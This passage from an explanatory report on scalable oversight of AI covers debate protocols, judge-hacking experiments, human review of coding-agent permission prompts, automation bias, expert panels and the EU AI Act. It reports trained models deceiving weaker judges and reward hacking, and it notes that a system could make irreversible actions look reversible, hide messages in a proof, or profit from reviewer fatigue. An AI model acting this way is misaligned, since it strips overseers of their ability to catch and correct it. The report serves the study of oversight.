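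The main theorem has two parts. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who can keep her average reward low. An honest Alice can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does, but only if she can answer every smaller claim that might come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

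An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 8%. In a proof with 20 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 20, so a 2% chance of error in each step could add up to a 40% chance that the proof fails.

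If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This error is safer than accepting a false claim, but it raises the false alarm rate. The protocol would also exclude many long chains of reasoning unless Alice could find a more stable way to present them.

The guarantee also requires a lot of computation from Bob, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each division. With four claims, that factor is 4,096, and with ten it is about a billion. With ρ = 4 and five levels of division, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/4,096 of a point, while the last round can be worth a whole point. A training method would have to detect that small difference reliably. The theorem applies to debaters who have settled into their best strategies, and it does not show that ordinary training would lead them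 to those strategies.

The person must also judge the last small claim correctly. This may be reasonable to expect when the claim is about one line of a program, but it isn't clear how anyone would divide "It is safe to tell the system this" into small claims with checkable answers.

The history of the theorem is a useful warning about checking. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who became co-authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. A written proof is meant to be easy to check, but someone has to do the checking carefully. (Formally checked mathematics gives that job to software.)

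### Whether the gap itself matters

No direct replication of the four oversight games seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several new experiments test whether the gap is the right thing to measure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems. Their only reward was the opinion of a judge, which did not see the right answer, on whether each solution was correct. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, then measured its miss rate as training continued.

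In one comparison Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the trained model began to fail sooner, which suggests that the size of the lead is not decisive. A judge 6.3 times as large as the model it was judging began to fail after about 17 training steps, while one 4.9 times as large began to fail after about 45. The second judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

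Judges of similar size also differed greatly. The table shows how three of them did with the smaller of the two trained models.

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Across the 12 combinations of model and judge, the final level of deception was more closely related to the judge's skill than to the capability gap. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two statistically, and the models were tiny by current standards. In all but one combination, the judge was also at least as large as the trained model, whereas a reviewer of a superhuman system would be less capable than the system.

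The mistakes were sometimes very simple. In one solution that the strongest judge accepted, the trained model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge could surely have done that sum. Checking is easier than producing, but this helps only if the reviewer actually checks the work instead of reading for general plausibility.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a larger model that soon became more capable than its judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy at mathematics eventually fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

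Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to fool this judge sooner, but letting the model answer the critic brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and a critic. A better procedure can therefore partly make up for a capability gap. The procedure needed careful adjustment, because without a word limit the critic soon learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

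Checking was harder than it sounds because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so a judge who found a flaw might have to solve the whole problem. For a reviewer, "Does this plan contain an unsafe step?" is a better question than "Will this plan work?", because finding one unsafe step is enough to answer it.

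Two other trials suggest that the best procedure depends on the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues' account of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is stronger in general may not be better at this. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with that procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of models as advisers.

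### From model judges to people

Model judges are convenient stand-ins for people but do not always respond the same way. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's answers but had mixed effects on model judges. Among models with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models had less room to improve because their initial answers were much better than people's. Still, a researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether debate helps people.

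A weighted vote had helped human judges, but neither it nor any other way of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even with more of them. When panels of identical models discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in panels made up of different models.

Model judges may also be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the three best judges accepted a wrong answer in about 60–65% of their mistakes. This share depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong, so it is not the rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but that no kind of reasoning protected judges from the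 biases tested.

To apply a curve like Engels and colleagues' to people, researchers would first have to place people on it by testing human Guards in the same games, with the time and records that real reviewers have. One number for general ability might not be enough, because a person can be much better than a model at noticing that a request is odd and much worse at reading code.

Extending the curve to far stronger systems is harder. Researchers could first use the lines fitted in 2025 to predict how newer models would perform, and then run the games. If the predictions failed for models a few hundred points stronger, they would deserve little trust for a superhuman system. Researchers would also need opponents made deceptive through training, since a model that is only prompted to deceive may not try very hard or very well. Even a series of correct predictions would not rule out a sudden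 change at some higher level, such as a system finding a form of argument that no human judge can resist.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make experiments with model judges more realistic. This chain resembles nested oversight. Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the estimate for each step still holds after the earlier steps have succeeded. If each generation learns from the previous one's judgements, it may inherit the same blind spots, so a fault that one judge misses could get past every later judge.

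## Evidence from review in practice

Judges in an experiment can usually give each question their full attention, but people at work often review dozens of requests a day in the middle of other tasks. Most of the data on this comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. They are not strictly confined, because they act on files and networks directly, but many ask before running a command, much as a confined AI might ask for permission.

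### Permission requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thinks many users are clicking reflexively. The announcement promotes an automated check that replaces the prompts, so the company had a reason to present human review as weak.

Users could approve 97% of an agent's requests whether they review them well or badly. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and its user refuses 300. If exactly 300 were dangerous, she may have caught them all. If only ten were dangerous, she may have refused nine of them along with 291 harmless ones. Or she may have approved all ten and refused 300 harmless requests because she disliked the agent's way of working. Most of what a coding agent does is routine, so even a very careful user would approve nearly everything.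 A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because users may be paying less attention or the agent may be making fewer bad requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. They reject only 3% of permission prompts, but the difference between the two rates is not a reliable measure of attention. People often reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design, whereas few have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Plans also tend to arrive before the work begins, when they are easier to change.

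To measure a miss rate, researchers have to plant requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

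The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what, and they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably have read more carefully. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start.

The result is still a serious warning, because the danger was meant to be obvious and the capability gap can therefore explain few of the misses. The 5% figure is also barely above the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject for any reason, which suggests that late in a session the testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

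Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

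### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

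Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The reasons for the interruptions also provide little evidence that users are guarding against danger. In 32% of cases users were supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the common reasons is specifically about safety.

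Watching is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, as much of programming can, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the first mistake is permanent. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If software could reliably identify those, a person would need to review about one action in 125 and might remain attentive. However, an AI model made these classifications from limited context, and a system trying to avoid review would have a reason to make an irreversible action look reversible.

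People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they did not.

### What agents stop to ask

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had a model sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns.

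| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

Only 11% of the stops were plain requests for approval, so a reviewer who concentrated on those would overlook most of the ways a system can get something from her. When an agent offers a choice between approaches, it also decides which ones to include, so a user who picks the better of two options may never learn of a safer third. A request for a password is a request for information, but it deserves at least as much care as a request for permission because the reply gives the system a new ability.

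The figures give the number of questions but do not measure their quality. Anthropic warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The figures also do not show how often an agent should have asked a question but did not.

### When the volume grows faster than the reviewers

Software companies also review an agent's finished work. A developer proposes a change to the code in a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technical head set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

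The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
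| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers were doing more work by the end of the period, even though they commented on a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, and the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99. Some of this increase was deliberate, because late in the period the company began to route some changes through automated review and approval.

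These changes did not show up in the usual measures of quality. Reviewers and authors still merged most pull requests, though the rate dropped from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as evidence that the new kind of review works as well as the old. A merge rate records the decisions of the reviewers whose standards are in question, and it would rise if they stopped reading and approved everything. Reversals are better evidence because somebody has to notice a problem before reversing a change. But they don't reveal defects that nobody has found, code that will be hard to maintain, or weaknesses that someone has deliberately hidden, as with Lampson's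 leaks.

Reviewers at this company were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. They were about as likely as other changes to receive a human review, and the shortage of reviewer attention affected both.

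The evidence from open-source software is more mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people, but were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from developers who did not own the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work written by people alone.

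*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Comments per thousand lines of code fell much further, and by June 2026 were at 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for changes with no trace of AI. Some of the latter probably also involved AI, since the analysis could count only use that left a trace.

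These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different counts. An AI-written change with 10% more comments but 60% more lines has about 31% fewer comments per line. The per-line figure is more relevant to someone worried about a single bad line.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, even when there is good reason not to. Fatigue can also lead a reviewer to approve a request carelessly, but a tired reviewer would be just as careless with a colleague's request. Anthropic's test with planted commands can't separate the two. An experiment could do so by telling some testers that a new employee had written the same prompts.

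Medicine offers clearer evidence, because doctors can compare a suggestion with an image in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

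Part of that drop comes from losing a useful hint, so it overstates the bias. Experience clearly helped, but it was far from a complete protection. The radiologists had everything they needed to reject a wrong suggestion, whereas a reviewer may not when a system describes its own surroundings to her.

Automated reviewers could add to the problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI tool was commenting on most changes by the end of the study period. A human reviewer who sees that the tool found nothing may feel safe approving the change without commenting. Their data cannot show how often this happened. It would be worth testing, because a company that counts such a change as reviewed twice may effectively have only the tool's review.

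### Experts who vet questions in advance

Yampolskiy's protocol relies on experts who check each question before anyone asks it. Universities and the makers of AI benchmarks do something similar, with plenty of time and no adversary, so their record gives some idea of how reliable such panels are under good conditions.

In *ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions*, Cheung and colleagues (2023) had five assessors rate 50 questions by ChatGPT and 50 by university staff without knowing who had written which. The two sets received similar scores overall, though the assessors rated ChatGPT's questions slightly lower for relevance. Experts may therefore find AI-written questions about as good as human ones, but the trial didn't measure how many faulty questions experts would let through, since nobody had planted any.

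Later audits of human-written benchmarks come closer to measuring that. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly on academic subjects, that nearly 1,000 experts wrote to test AI systems. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first put each proposed question to several leading AI models and kept it only if the models generally failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and trained expert reviewers chose the questions to include.

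Reviewers did not have to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues recognised this limitation. They later offered rewards for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The benchmark's organisers did their own check and arrived at 18%.

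*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions with the help of domain experts and AI models. It accepted 668 as released (27%), repaired 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. Some repairs fixed ambiguous wording, missing assumptions or faulty notation, so the repaired share is not an estimate of wrong answers. An uncertain question may be sound but need a specialist whom the team did not have.

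Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba found that AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions with faulty wording or answers after those questions were repaired. This is encouraging but not fully independent confirmation, because models had also helped find the faults. Human experts made the final decisions.

The first filter probably made the reviewers' job harder. A model that answers correctly will "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so the filter nearly always lets such questions through. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and that the models failed all of them. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%. A confined AI's reviewers could face the same problem if an automated filter passed them only the requests it could not interpret. Those requests would include a much higher share of errors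 than the full set, and each would take longer to check.

Errors also occur in mathematics problems, even though each problem usually has one definite answer. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level problems written by mathematicians for the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 to 43 problems.

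All of these figures measure correctness, not safety. A question about a virus can be precise and have a correct official answer that nobody should publish. *Humanity's Last Exam* had one safety rule, a ban on content related to weapons of mass destruction, but the audits did not look for breaches of it. The figures still suggest caution about expert panels, because correctness is easier to check than safety. The experts had a written answer, an accompanying solution, and an author who wanted them to find mistakes.

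### How much two experts have in common

More reviewers per question would catch more errors if they notice different things. Some evidence on this comes from scientific journals and conferences, which usually ask several experts to review each paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

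Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first reviewer's points. If each reviewer independently noticed 26% of all the problems in a paper, three reviewers together would notice about 59%. The true figure could be higher for serious problems, since many of the points made by only one reviewer were minor or wrong.

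Three AI models also reviewed the papers. For the best of them, GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But when Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers, 21% overlapped if both reviewers were models, compared with 3% if both were people. A panel of three models would therefore add less than its size suggests, and a panel of people and models seems better.

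In safety review, one person's objection is often enough to block a question. Low agreement between reviewers is then an advantage if each catches different dangers, but much less useful if it arises because each objects to harmless things.

### Proofs that software can check

A reviewer has less to read if software can do part of the checking. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, well-tested program confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

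Without formal proofs, reviewing the collection's 722 manuscripts would take one expert more than six years of full-time work at two working days per manuscript, which is quick for original research. The review would also need experts from many different fields, and they would miss some errors, as the reviewers of FrontierMath did.

With a formal proof, nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid, but a person still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. Suppose the manuscript claims a result about all whole numbers above 100, but the formal version mistakenly covers only those above 100 and below 50. There are no such numbers, so the formal theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept it. A mathematician also has to read the definitions, check that the proof doesn't assume what it was meant to establish, and judge whether the result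 is new or interesting. Even with these checks, the reviewer of a long proof may have to read only two pages instead of eighty.

OpenAI acknowledged that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Journals often take months to referee one long mathematical paper, so it will probably be some time before outside mathematicians have checked most of those results. But anyone with the files can rerun the checker on the formally proved results.

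This is probably the best existing example of people reviewing work that many of them could not have produced. It depends on an exact statement of what counts as correct. Most safety questions lack one, although engineers can write one for narrower claims, such as that a program never writes outside one folder. Lean also accepts any valid proof, so the system could still hide a message in its choice of proof.

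### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that set out what human overseers of an AI system must understand. It applies to systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", which include many of those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

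- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Much of this matches what a reviewer of a confined AI would need, and it is unusual for a law to mention automation bias by name. But awareness of the bias may not help much by itself if a reviewer has already answered 50 prompts that day. Her employer also has to give her fewer prompts or more time. A separate part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

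The first requirement also becomes harder to meet as systems improve. A bank employee can learn the limits of a program that scores loan applications. But if a system is more capable than the person overseeing it, even its developers may not know everything it can do, and the overseer can't understand limits that nobody has found.

Nothing on the list specifically covers the system's surroundings, yet in 2026 several developers discovered that test environments they had thought were isolated were not. An overseer who perfectly understood a system in one of these environments could still have approved a dangerous action because she was wrong about what it could reach.

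Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most dangerous requests. If each caught 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, and their lapses were independent, together they would catch about 25%.

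These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, so a laboratory that kept a confined AI for its own experiments would usually have no duty under Article 14 even after those dates.
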